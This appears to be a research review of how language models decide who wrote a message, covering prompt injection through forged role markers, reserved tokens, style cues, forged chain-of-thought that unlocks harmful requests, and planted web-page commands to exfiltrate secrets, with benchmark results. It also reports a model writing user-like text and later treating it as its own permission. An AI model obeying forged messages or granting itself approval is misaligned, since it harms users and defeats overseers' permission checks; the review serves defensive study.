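To test what makes a reserved marker effective, Zhan and colleagues kept all the tokens of the forged block and changed only the input vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the genuine vectors, 96.1% with the vector of a different reserved token unrelated to message boundaries, and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's fragments. A similar vector from Llama's ordinary vocabulary worked equally well, so the effect does not depend on a token's official status. On Qwen3-8B, the other reserved token's vector also kept the attack at full strength, though the differences were small because the marker's spelling has such a large effect on that model.

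When Zhan and colleagues replaced the word "system" in the block with "user", the gap on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B changed by no more than 3 points. The text still came through the tool channel, but now it imitated the user. These models seem to treat the marker as the start of a new message with instructions, and to follow the instruction under either role. If they had been applying a strict priority order, a forged system message might have worked better than a forged user message. Only GLM-4.5 showed a large difference, which arose because the split version of the fake user message was a much more effective attack than the split version of the fake system message.

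Models apparently acquire this response during instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions and measured how strongly each favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. All three tuned models favoured the attacker's tool more with reserved markers than with split ones. None of the base models did, and two favoured it less. This is probably because reserved markers appear in this training only where a message really begins or ends, so their vectors become a reliable sign of a boundary.

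However, the size of this preference predicts behaviour poorly. It was twice as large in Qwen3-8B as in Seed-OSS-36B, although reserved tokens made far more difference to attacks on Seed-OSS. Evidence from three pairs of models can support the direction of the change, but not much more.

Part of a forgery's authority therefore comes from a learned vector. This vector is distinct from the text's true origin, since the models in the experiment responded to it even inside a tool result. It is also distinct from writing style, since wording and layout were the same in every version that Zhan and colleagues compared to calculate $\Delta$. The vector is reliable evidence of a source only when the server keeps it out of untrusted text. Several proposals would change the model's architecture so that role information doesn't depend on markers alone. Providers of hosted models can block reserved tokens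 in outside text, but Edelman and colleagues found that these models still often accept imitations made of ordinary tokens, so they must be taking some of their cues from elsewhere in the message.

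## Do models recognise a speaker by the marker or by the writing?

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues argue that a language model identifies a speaker mostly by how the text sounds and gives the genuine role markers little weight. Text that sounds like a trusted role then gains that role's authority, which they call role confusion. They support this with measurements of the model's internal activations and tests of whether models obey forged text.

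### How a role probe works

A role probe reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. In ordinary conversations, the markers always match the style of the writing. Text inside user markers reads like questions and requests, so a probe trained on these conversations could score well just by learning what a question looks like.

Ye and colleagues therefore used text with no speaker. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each from large text collections, mostly web pages, and put each one inside the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. For example, a snippet about a barbecue class appears once as a user's message and once as a tool result. The wording is identical in all five copies, so the probe can tell them apart only by the effect of the markers. Ye and colleagues also left out the activations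 of the markers themselves, so the probe had to learn how a marker affects the activations of the text after it.

The text's position could still have revealed its role. In many reasoning models, the final reply follows a block of reasoning within the same assistant message, so text in the assistant role appears later. To control for this, Ye and colleagues filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the other copies.

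For each layer, they then fitted a multinomial logistic regression. If $h_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$
P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}
$$

where the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ are what the probe learns for each role. The probability for the user role is the token's user reading (Userness in the paper), and the probability for the reasoning role is its reasoning reading (CoTness, after "chain of thought"). Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it recognised roles both in neutral passages it had not seen and in real conversations, which it had never been trained on. Unless stated otherwise, their figures come from the middle layers.

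### Taking the markers away

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Ye and colleagues ran the conversation through the model with its correct markers, then with no markers, and then with all the text inside one pair of user markers. The table gives the average reading, in percent, for each text's original role.

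| Text originally written as | Correct markers | No markers | All inside user markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Assistant's reply | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| User's message | 74 | 75 | 82 |

Surprisingly, the probe's readings hardly change without markers (middle column). The probe learned only what markers do to text, so its readings should have fallen to about chance. In the last column, the reasoning is marked as the user's, but the probe's user reading is only 2%.

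Suppose the activations are roughly the sum of a part due to the markers, $m$, a part due to the style, $s$, and a remainder. The probe's score for a role then contains $w_r \cdot m + w_r \cdot s$. In training only $m$ differed between the copies, so $w_r$ points in a direction in which markers move the activations. A high reading without markers means that style moves them in the same direction, and apparently further. The model could still represent markers and style differently along some other direction, which this probe would miss. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call the two signals the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

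They repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 real conversations, in which each model wrote its own replies. This time they put the whole conversation inside tool markers, which is closer to what happens when an agent reads a planted command on a web page. The readings below, in percent, are for the text users wrote.

| Model | User reading, user markers | User reading, tool markers | Tool reading, tool markers |
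|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Tool markers lowered the user reading by 3 to 12 points, so they have some effect, but nothing like the fall to zero that a reliable marker would produce. Replies in the assistant's style kept an assistant reading of 85 to 98% inside tool markers. The pattern held through all the layers, so the models don't seem to correct the reading later on. (System text is an exception to the rule of style, since its reading depends mostly on position.)

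These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, where adding reserved tokens without changing the wording raised an attack's success by 39 to 66 points on three of four models. The two teams tested different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also placed the markers differently. Zhan and colleagues put a forged marker shortly before the planted instruction, whereas Ye and colleagues put one genuine pair around an entire conversation, so the opening marker could be hundreds of tokens away from the text they measured. A model might respond strongly to a nearby marker but rely more on style as the text goes on. The probes may also favour style because they were trained on single messages, with no examples of one role following another.

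The reasoning results depend on gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues single out in a longer write-up of the paper as unusually good at separating all the roles. They report that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well along a straight line in its activations, but that fewer did so for reasoning.

### Forging the model's own reasoning

How a model internally identifies a speaker matters for security only if it affects what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this with forged passages of the target model's reasoning. They had another language model write each passage, which concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They then sent the request and the passage together in one user message, without searching for a variant that worked.

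Six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4% of 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark when asked directly. With forged reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three versions of GPT-5 complied between 17% and 52% of the time. The average across the six models was about 60%. The attack also worked 74 to 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2.

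In a second test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send a file of secrets to an outside site. The user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. When the command merely sounded like a user's, most models followed it no more than 2% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b followed it 26% of the time. When forged reasoning accompanied the command, every model followed it between 56% and 70% of the time.

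These tests used models from 2025. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in their write-up that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. The success rates therefore apply to an earlier generation of models, but they are still useful evidence of how the attack worked.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the forged passages worked because their arguments were good. They replaced the justifications with absurd ones, which made permission depend on the colour of the user's shirt or on whether he owned a dog. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. If the models had weighed the passages as a stranger's claims, the gap would presumably have been larger. The result fits the idea that the models treated the passages as conclusions they had already reached, but it would also fit models that give little scrutiny to any confident statement about policy.

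### Same argument, different prose

If style makes the forgery work, removing the style should stop it. Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite each forged passage in more normal language while keeping the argument intact. The average success rate of the attack fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model tested.

The change also showed up in the probe's readings. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages had an average reading for reasoning of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning in the same conversations, possibly because the forgeries contained more of the typical features of reasoning. The reading started low and climbed as the passage went on. After the rewriting, the average reasoning reading was 29% and the user reading was 63%, so the probe mostly identified the reworded passages correctly as user text.

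To find out which features mattered, Ye and colleagues changed them separately:

| Change to the forged passage | Reasoning reading (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| First-person plural pronouns replaced | 75 | 58 |
| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65 | 42 |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60 | 42 |
| Clipped sentences made into ordinary prose | 42 | 26 |
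| Full rewriting | 20 | 10 |

As the reading falls, the success rate falls or stays the same. The paper reports these results as being for gpt-oss-20b, but the success rates in the top and bottom rows equal the averages for all six models, and forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on gpt-oss-20b in the main test. The order of the rows is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

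The most typical phrase is "The user", which often opens gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. Replacing it weakened the attack by 19 points. Even the space before a word can matter. The model's reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token from a mid-sentence "The". Only the token without the space strongly increases how much the model reads the text as reasoning.

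Rewriting can change how persuasive a text is as well as its style. Ordinary prose may sound less certain or less like policy, and it may make a bad argument easier to see. The results with absurd justifications count against part of this objection, because the quality of the argument made so little difference. The single-phrase change does too, because replacing "The user" seems unlikely to make an argument much less convincing. But the full rewriting changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of style, as one of the paper's authors conceded in a reply to Mogford, a professional security tester who repeated some of the experiments.

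### Announcing a source

Users have no single style to remove, so Ye and colleagues varied the user reading with their 212 framings of a single planted command, whose own wording never changed. Of these, 73 plainly stated where the command came from, 42 were headers from other models' chat formats, 67 were altered versions of such headers, and 30 gave no sign of a role. The agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, read the command on a web page, so the command arrived as tool output, and the successful framings mostly imitated the user.

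Ye and colleagues measured the user reading only on the words of the command. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%, so the text around a command changed how the model represented the command itself. The five highest readings all came from framings that looked like chat markers. This makes "style" a slightly misleading name for what the experiment varied, though the paper uses the word broadly, for any cue an attacker can control.

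Across 1,000 attempts, attack success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user readings to 70% in the group with the highest. For forged reasoning, it rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest, across 626 attempts. Ye and colleagues took all these readings before the model generated any text.

The user reading still had a strong effect on attack success in a regression that controlled for the role each framing declared, so the link is probably not just a result of user-naming framings being better attacks. The coefficient of 6.01 means that a rise of ten percentage points in the user reading multiplied the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8. At the same reading, naming the user rather than the assistant multiplied the odds by another 2.3. This second effect should have disappeared if a declaration worked only by changing the perceived role and the probe measured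 that role perfectly. Either the probe is imprecise, which is likely, or declarations also work in some other way.

### Does the reading cause the obedience?

A probe reading may accompany obedience without producing it. Mogford compares this to a thermometer, whose reading predicts who is ill even though cooling it would not cure them. He reproduced the direction of the paper's main results on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card, then tried to change the probe reading directly without changing the text.

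Mogford first used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations as it runs. With the reasoning reading pushed to about 93% in both cases, reworded forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and styled ones 75%. He later withdrew his conclusion that the reading doesn't matter, because a second test suggested that his method was too weak to show an effect even if one existed. In that test, he steered along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed behaviour but barely did.

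Replacing activations outright was strong enough to change the success rate, which fell from 75% to 25% when he copied the activations of the reworded passage into a run with the styled one. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much, so the fall couldn't be attributed to the role. With only 16 questions, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

Mogford also found that about 95% of the internal difference between styled and reworded passages lay outside the directions the role probe uses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because passages in different words differ in many ways unrelated to who is speaking. His more damaging finding is that, among passages of the same style, the reasoning reading no longer predicted which attacks would succeed. The rise from 9% to 90% came from a set of half styled and half reworded passages, so it may largely reflect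 the difference between those two halves.

In his reply, the paper's author agreed that the probe's direction measures the model's role feature but doesn't control it. He based the causal claim instead on the agent experiment, with an argument that economists use when they can't manipulate a cause directly. The experiment changes the framing and keeps the command fixed, and both the probe's user reading and the command's success change with the framing. Success can't have caused the reading, because the reading came first. A hidden common cause would have to respond to genuine markers when the content is fixed, respond to a false declaration of the user role, and make the model comply. He argues that anything that does all three is the role or a component of it.

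The argument is good, but it assumes that the framing affects obedience only through the perceived role. Some of the framings with the lowest user readings presented the command as an entry in a chat history or as a value in a data record. A model could correctly attribute these framings and the successful ones to the web page, and still treat a sentence in a record as something to report and a bare request as something to do. For example, a page might contain the sentence "name the fields in snake_case" once as a request and once inside an old log. A reader who knew that both came from the page would still see that only the first was a request.

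Being a live request is arguably part of what makes text a user's. The causal claim then holds, but it is weaker, because the probe might track whether a sentence is there to be acted on without much information about who wrote it. Zhan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B also suggest this, since genuine markers helped the attacker about equally whether the forged message named the system or the user. The difference hardly matters for defending an agent, because the model should treat a command on a web page as neither user text nor a live request. It matters more for a forged system prompt. User text is already there to be acted on, so a user gains from the forgery only if the model also ranks requests by who made them.

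### Other models and other cues

Ye and colleagues probed only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and both curves linking probe readings to success come from gpt-oss-20b. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) extended the test to two more models of similar size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They adapted the probes to measure how much planted text resembled system text, whereas the original experiment measured how much it resembled user text. The planted text was in a user message, under a heading that marked it as external content.

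Gupta and Tembey measured the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is chance. Successful attacks reached 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma, while failed attacks reached 0.631 and 0.757. Successful attacks looked more like system text than failed ones on both models, although the gap on Gemma was small. Gupta and Tembey warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also produce such gaps. They had strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, and the strengthened attacks account for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. A method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than the role probe did on both models, at 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma.

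Edelman and colleagues challenge the claim about style more directly. They asked models whether a given message was a tool result, and tested misleading content and fake markers separately. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 was more often fooled by the content. They conclude that models differ in how much they rely on each kind of cue. They also call the single-message probes an "inconsistent interpretability tool" and got more reliable detection from probes trained on whole artificial conversations.

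That criticism applies more to the exact percentages than to the main finding, because a probe that misses some forgeries can still show that style raises the user reading. But "style is the role" is too strong as a general claim about language models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models often infer the role from whatever usually goes with it, including cues that an attacker can copy, and that the genuine marker is one influence among several.

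The mistake can happen without an attacker. According to the longer write-up, Claude sometimes writes text in its own reply that sounds like a user's command, then acts on it in a later turn as if the user had given it. An agent that needs a person's permission for an important step could therefore give itself that permission.

### Recognising attacks and perceiving roles

Ye and colleagues, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways a model can resist a planted command. It may perceive that the text is tool output and therefore has no authority, or it may recognise a type of attack from its training. If a web page tells an agent to name its data fields in snake_case, a model that recognises the text as tool output ignores the instruction, but one that relies on remembered attacks has no reason to, because the instruction does not resemble an attack.

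They conclude that current defences rely mostly on recognition. They cite their own results and those of Nasr and colleagues, whose human testers nearly always broke through the defences of models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Developers can train against the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but a person keeps changing the wording until something works. The testers' success is good evidence that the defences are brittle, but it doesn't show that the models misidentified the speaker, because persuasion can also work on a model that has identified the speaker correctly.

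Ye and colleagues also argue that recognition has a drawback even when it works. To catch forged reasoning by its appearance, a model has to treat everything that sounds like reasoning as suspect, including its own. It may then stop acting on what it has written, which would mislead people who read its reasoning to understand its behaviour. The researchers believe this has already happened in the newer closed models, which seem to reject forged reasoning because it doesn't sound like their own, but they offer this as an impression, without a measurement. If that is right, the defence also relies on style, and a better imitation should defeat it.

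The best reply is that a model can resist a malicious instruction without knowing who wrote it or having seen such an attack before, by checking whether the instruction serves the user's task. Sending a file of secrets to a stranger does not help to summarise a web page. Knowing the role is also not enough. Under OpenAI's rules, a coding assistant may follow a naming rule in the project's configuration file but should ignore the same rule on an unrelated web page. Both arrive as tool output, so the model can distinguish them only by considering the task.

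A model may also notice an attack and still not resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected a planted instruction in the model's activations. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

Ye and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. A model that judges requests by whether they look acceptable will sometimes refuse the real user, who may have a good reason to upload a file, and the model then has control instead of the user. Judging by the task also fails when the planted instruction is plausible. For example, an agent preparing a data file might get a tool result containing what looks like a new message from the user, asking for snake_case after all. The request fits the task, and people do change their minds about such things, so the agent can tell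 that the message is fake only by checking where it came from.

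## How often do current models take a forged message for a real one?

Edelman and colleagues published the most direct measurements in October 2026. Their agent experiments test whether a model carries out a forged user request placed in a tool result. The forger copies both the wording of a user message and the role markers around it. The copied markers reach the model as ordinary tokens, so a model that accepted only reserved tokens as message boundaries would never mistake the forgery for a real message.

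### Why a forged request needs a real one for comparison

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested attackers' instructions on six open-weight models in AgentDojo, both in plain text and inside a forged chat template. The template raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05%. On GLM-4.5 the forged template succeeded only 20.3% of the time, which is hard to interpret because the model may have recognized most of the forgeries, or may have taken them for real messages and still refused the tasks.

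Models are quite likely to refuse some of AgentDojo's tasks. One is to forward a security code from the inbox to someone else and then delete the sent email. A model might refuse to do this even if its real user asked, so a refusal doesn't show who it thought sent the message.

Edelman and colleagues therefore ran the attacker's tasks in two ways. In the control, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, waits for it to finish and then asks for the attacker's task directly. In the injected version, the user asks only for the ordinary task, and the attacker's task comes in a tool result. The tool result contains a forged exchange in which the assistant appears to have already replied and the user appears to make a new request.

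Each model was tested on more than a hundred pairs of tasks drawn at random from AgentDojo's "workspace" group. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model completed the attacker's task. It also gives the success rate for forged messages as a percentage of the rate for real ones, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Real user | Forged user | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
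| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

Opus 5 looks about twice as safe as Gemini 3 Pro in the forged column because it was reluctant to do the tasks, and it was just as reluctant when the real user asked. Its ratio of forged to real compliance is over 100% but within the margin of error of 100%, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that it trusts forgeries more than users. Only Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 complied much less often with the forged user than with the real one.

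### What the attacker could type

Many programs escape the text they return, replacing characters such as line breaks and quotation marks with codes so that the text can't pass for part of the surrounding format. AgentDojo, which writes tool results in a data format called YAML, does this by default. Edelman and colleagues switched escaping off to test whether the models could tell where text came from, rather than test the tools' defences. This favours the attacker, and they warn against comparing their results with ordinary AgentDojo scores.

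They also reran the test on two models with escaping. With YAML output, GPT-5.4 carried out forged requests 86.6% as often as real ones (95% confidence interval 76.7 to 95.9), but the attack failed on Opus 5. With output in JSON, another common data format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The ratios were this high even though escaped text looks much less like a chat message, because its line breaks become visible codes inside a long string. It is unclear why YAML protected Opus 5 and JSON didn't.

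Edelman and colleagues also found a flaw in AgentDojo's software that let attacks on over 60% of task pairs succeed before the agent had done anything. They left those attacks out of their figures.

### Everyday tasks

A simpler testbed avoids most refusals by drawing the user's and the attacker's requests from the same pool of 24 tasks, which cover bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating. Each task requires the agent to look something up and then take one specific action. For example, the user might ask the agent to read the latest email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email names a time and place. The forged message might ask it to forward the email if it comes from a certain person. No two tasks in the same setting require the same action, so the agent's next tool call shows whose request it followed.

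Without an injection, every model made the right call more than 95% of the time. With one, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task in 100% of cases, Sonnet 5 in 98.8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower rate may not reflect general resistance, since it had one of the highest ratios on AgentDojo. Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio on AgentDojo, yet the attack succeeded every time here. It may have misattributed more messages in this testbed, or been more willing to follow harmless instructions even when it had recognised where they came from.

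### How much of the success is misattribution?

A simple formula separates these two explanations. Neither the formula nor the estimates that follow from it come from Edelman and colleagues. Let $m$ be the chance that the model attributes the forged text to the user, $h$ the chance that it obeys text it attributes to the user, and $l$ the chance that it obeys text it correctly attributes to a tool. The attack then succeeds with probability

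$$
s = mh + (1-m)\,l
$$

The control condition measures $h$, provided that the model treats a forged message it has accepted exactly like a real one. Dividing by $h$ gives

$$
\frac{s}{h} = m + (1-m)\,\frac{l}{h}
$$

The second term can't be negative, so the ratio in the table is an upper limit on $m$. Opus 4.8 misattributed at most about 63% of the forged messages, and GPT-5.4 at most about 96%.

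How far $m$ lies below the limit depends on $l$, which Edelman and colleagues did not measure. To measure it, they would have had to put the same requests into tool results without any forgery. As long as $h$ is greater than $l$, $m$ is below one half only if $l$ is greater than $2s - h$. For $m$ to be that low, GPT-5.4 would have to follow instructions it recognized as tool output almost 46% of the time. The figure is about 21% for Sonnet 5 and about 9% for Opus 4.8.

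Other tests give a rough idea of $l$. Chang and colleagues ran six models in AgentDojo, and plain injections succeeded between 0.3% and 17.5% of the time, depending on the model. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports results for 1,130 injection attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.8. Those attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as destroying data, so $l$ could well be higher for AgentDojo's milder tasks. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-5.4 misattributed most of the forged messages. The same is plausible for Opus 4.8, but it depends on $l$, which nobody has measured for that model on these tasks.

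The limit fails if $h$ differs between the two conditions. In the injected version, the invented exchange makes it look as if the agent has already started on the new request, which might make it more willing to continue. The exchange also has the user ask for an earlier tool call to be repeated, which is odd and might make the agent less willing. If the agent was less willing to obey a forged message it took for real than a message from a real user, the ratio could understate $m$.

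The rates are also averages over many tasks, so each task counts in proportion to how often the model would do it for a real user. Tasks that the model always refuses drop out of the ratio, so it could misattribute every forged request for something seriously harmful without this appearing in the table.

The ratio would be a much looser limit for a user who imitates the system prompt, because users are allowed to give instructions and $l$ is therefore far from zero. For example, if the operator hasn't chosen a naming style, a user who asks for snake_case gets it without forging anything. We could then learn almost nothing about attribution from a ratio close to 100%.

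### When stricter ranking helps the forger

Suppose a developer trains a model to respect the priority order more strictly, so that $h$ rises by some amount $d$ and $l$ falls by the same amount. The attacker's success changes by

$$
md - (1-m)d = (2m-1)\,d
$$

This is negative only if $m$ is below one half. Suppose training moves a model from $h = 0.95$ and $l = 0.05$ to $h = 0.99$ and $l = 0.01$. If the model misattributes 10% of forgeries, the success rate falls from 0.140 to 0.108. If it misattributes 80%, the success rate rises from 0.770 to 0.794, because the model now obeys the supposed user more reliably.

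The rise is small, and training need not change both numbers equally. Lowering $l$ without changing $h$ never helps the attacker, but it has almost no benefit when $l$ is already near zero. Lowering $h$ would make the model less useful to its real users, so $m$ is the number left to work on.

The change from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 looks like an example. Anthropic tested both models in 40 coding scenarios against an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. With reasoning switched on, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. On Edelman and colleagues' AgentDojo test, however, the forged-to-real ratio rose from 63% to 104%. Both results fit the formula if Opus 5 became much better at ignoring instructions it recognised as tool output but no better at recognising them. This is only one possible explanation, because the two tests use different tasks and attacks,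 and $m$ depends on the quality of the forgery as well as on the model. Anthropic's figures also exclude the effect of the separate detectors that screen tool results in many of its products.

### Asking the model who said what

In their "Who Said What" task, Edelman and colleagues ask the model whether a few quoted words came from a tool result. They also used this task to test two kinds of misleading cue separately.

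To create misleading content, they merged several consecutive messages from real agent conversations into one. A user's request might end up unmarked in the middle of a tool message. They then asked the model which role the words in the middle belonged to. A model that relies on the real markers correctly answers that the request is part of the tool message, while one that relies on wording assigns it to the user.

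To test fake structure, the researchers filled all the messages with random text from the internet, so that the wording gave no hint of who was speaking. They then put imitation markers and role names around part of a message. A model can misidentify the speaker in this test only by trusting the imitation markers.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled mainly by fake structure, and GPT-5.4 more often by misleading content. On a version of the task built from the simpler testbed, Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, answered every question correctly when the conversation was clean and every question incorrectly when it contained either kind of cue. Guessing would have gotten about half the answers right, so the model was consistently following the false cues.

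The comparison between the two cues is biased towards structure, because Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of imitation marker on each model and reported the most effective one, but used only one method of producing misleading content. The results also changed with the wording of the question. Models that were more vulnerable to one cue seemed to be more resistant to the other, but the researchers caution that this pattern is probably weaker than it appears.

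A model's answer to a question about a message's source does not always reflect how it treated the message. In a separate check with 1,000 conversations per condition, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B never misattributed part of a clean tool result and always misattributed part of an injected one. But when the injection also told the model how to answer questions about sources, Gemma answered correctly almost every time and still took the forged message for a real one.

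### Style, structure and tokens

Three research teams have given seemingly different answers about what models use to identify a message's source. Ye and colleagues point to style, Zhan and colleagues to reserved tokens, and Edelman and colleagues to a mixture of content and structure that varies between models.

The disagreement is partly about terms, because Ye and colleagues' argument for style also includes other cues that an attacker can copy, such as headers from other chat formats, which Edelman and colleagues would count as structure. Both teams are describing ordinary text that looks like a role marker and that models treat as one.

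The experiments also varied different things. Edelman and colleagues' proof about small transformers contains a formula that makes this easier to see. In simplified form, the network computes a score

$$
z = (1-w)\,c + w\,r
$$

and attributes a message to the user if $z$ is positive and to a tool if it is negative. The number $c$ represents the wording. It is an average over nearby words of the logarithm of how common each word is in user messages relative to tool results. The number $r$ represents structure, and is 1 if the latest start marker that the network accepts belongs to a user message and −1 if it belongs to a tool message. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1.

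Suppose that a tool result contains a request worded like a user's, with $c = 0.6$ (an invented figure). The genuine marker identifies the text as tool output, so $r = -1$. With $w = 0.2$, the score is $0.48 - 0.2 = 0.28$, and the network attributes the request to the user because of its wording alone. With $w = 0.5$, the score is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, and the network correctly attributes the request to the tool. But if the attacker adds a fake user marker and the network accepts it, $r$ becomes 1, the score rises to $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, and the network again attributes the request to the user.

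Ye and colleagues tested genuine markers against contrary wording, while Zhan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied how convincing a forged marker was. The two results are compatible, because a cue can have a strong effect in one experiment without being the strongest cue in general. Nobody has shown that large models compute anything like this sum.

Studies disagree on how well imitation markers made of ordinary tokens work. In Zhan and colleagues' direct-harm test, these markers succeeded only 11 to 40% of the time on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. Edelman and colleagues got above 95% on most commercial models and suggest that the attack needs a better implementation. They forged a whole exchange to fit the conversation, whereas Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block for each model family, with the instruction in a fake system message. Better wording may make up for a weaker marker.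 Even Zhan and colleagues' simpler attack did much better once they searched for other spellings of the markers that contained no reserved token, reaching 92.2% on Llama-3.1 and 70.4% on GLM-4.5.

Chang and colleagues' data show that Qwen3-235B responded mostly to the content of a forged conversation, while gpt-oss-120b responded mostly to forged markers. They had a language model write seven-turn conversations leading up to the attacker's request, and put them into tool results with the speakers named in plain words. On AgentDojo, this raised the attack's success rate on Qwen from 17.5% to 60.9%, and adding forged markers raised it to 80.5%. On gpt-oss, the attack succeeded only 3.6% of the time with the plain conversation, but 55.5% with forged markers. Some of Qwen's response may be to persuasion, because the invented conversations also argue for the attacker's task.

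The gpt-oss result is hard to explain with a simple version of the style theory, because Ye and colleagues found, using probes, that the gpt-oss models still represented user-style text as the user's inside tool markers. Perhaps gpt-oss-120b also took the plain conversation for user text but declined to act on it, or perhaps it read a conversation with named speakers as a transcript to report rather than answer. Laddha and colleagues, who studied conflicting instructions without forgery, likewise found that Qwen models and gpt-oss follow different cues.

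Models also differ in how exact a forgery must be to succeed. In Chang and colleagues' other benchmark, InjecAgent, a forgery in GLM-4.5's own template succeeded 57.2% of the time, while forgeries in each of six other models' templates succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. That fits with GLM-4.5's dependence on reserved tokens, if the forged markers reached it as reserved tokens. For GPT-4o, an older commercial model, the forgery could be far less exact. Its template isn't public, but on AgentDojo a forgery in the gpt-oss format succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for plain text.

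Keeping reserved tokens out of tool results should therefore protect some models a lot and others hardly at all. To find out how much each cue contributes, researchers would have to vary the wording, the spelling of the markers and the token ids independently on the same model. None of these studies varies all three. Outsiders can't run that experiment on commercial models because they can send only text.

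## Does a system prompt get its weight from its role, its position or its label?

A user who forges an operator's policy can copy its heading and tone, but not its place at the start of the conversation or, if the server handles role markers properly, its role. The forgery's effect therefore depends on how much of a system prompt's weight comes from its wording. Ordinary conversations don't reveal this, because a genuine system prompt has the first position, the system role and the wording of a policy together.

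Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark called WhoWins to separate the effects of role, position and label. It has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and two to five instructions that can't all be followed in one reply. None of the instructions is forged, and the text of each stays fixed while its delivery changes. A program scores what the model does: which tool it calls first, where it writes a file, which format it uses, in what order it takes three steps, or whether it refuses an action. The team collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models. The Qwen models ran with their written reasoning on and off, for a total of 26 model settings. The percentages below are calculated only from replies that clearly followed one of the competing instructions.

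### The same policy in two roles

In the main comparison, a line under a heading that labels it operator policy or repository configuration comes before a conflicting line from the user, a tool result or a saved note. The first line is in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) in one version, and in a user message under the same heading in the other.

If the system role gave the policy extra authority, the first version should win more often. In tasks that required a tool call or a file write, it won less often in all 26 settings, by 6.41 to 48.75 percentage points. The gap was largest for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, but it was also 11 and 14 points for the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages.

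Laddha and colleagues point out, however, that chat templates write tool descriptions into the system or developer message, so the real policy stands beside them and the labelled copy comes after them. The loss did not appear in any of the 26 settings when the task was about output format and needed no tools. The tool descriptions may therefore be weakening the effect of the policy beside them.

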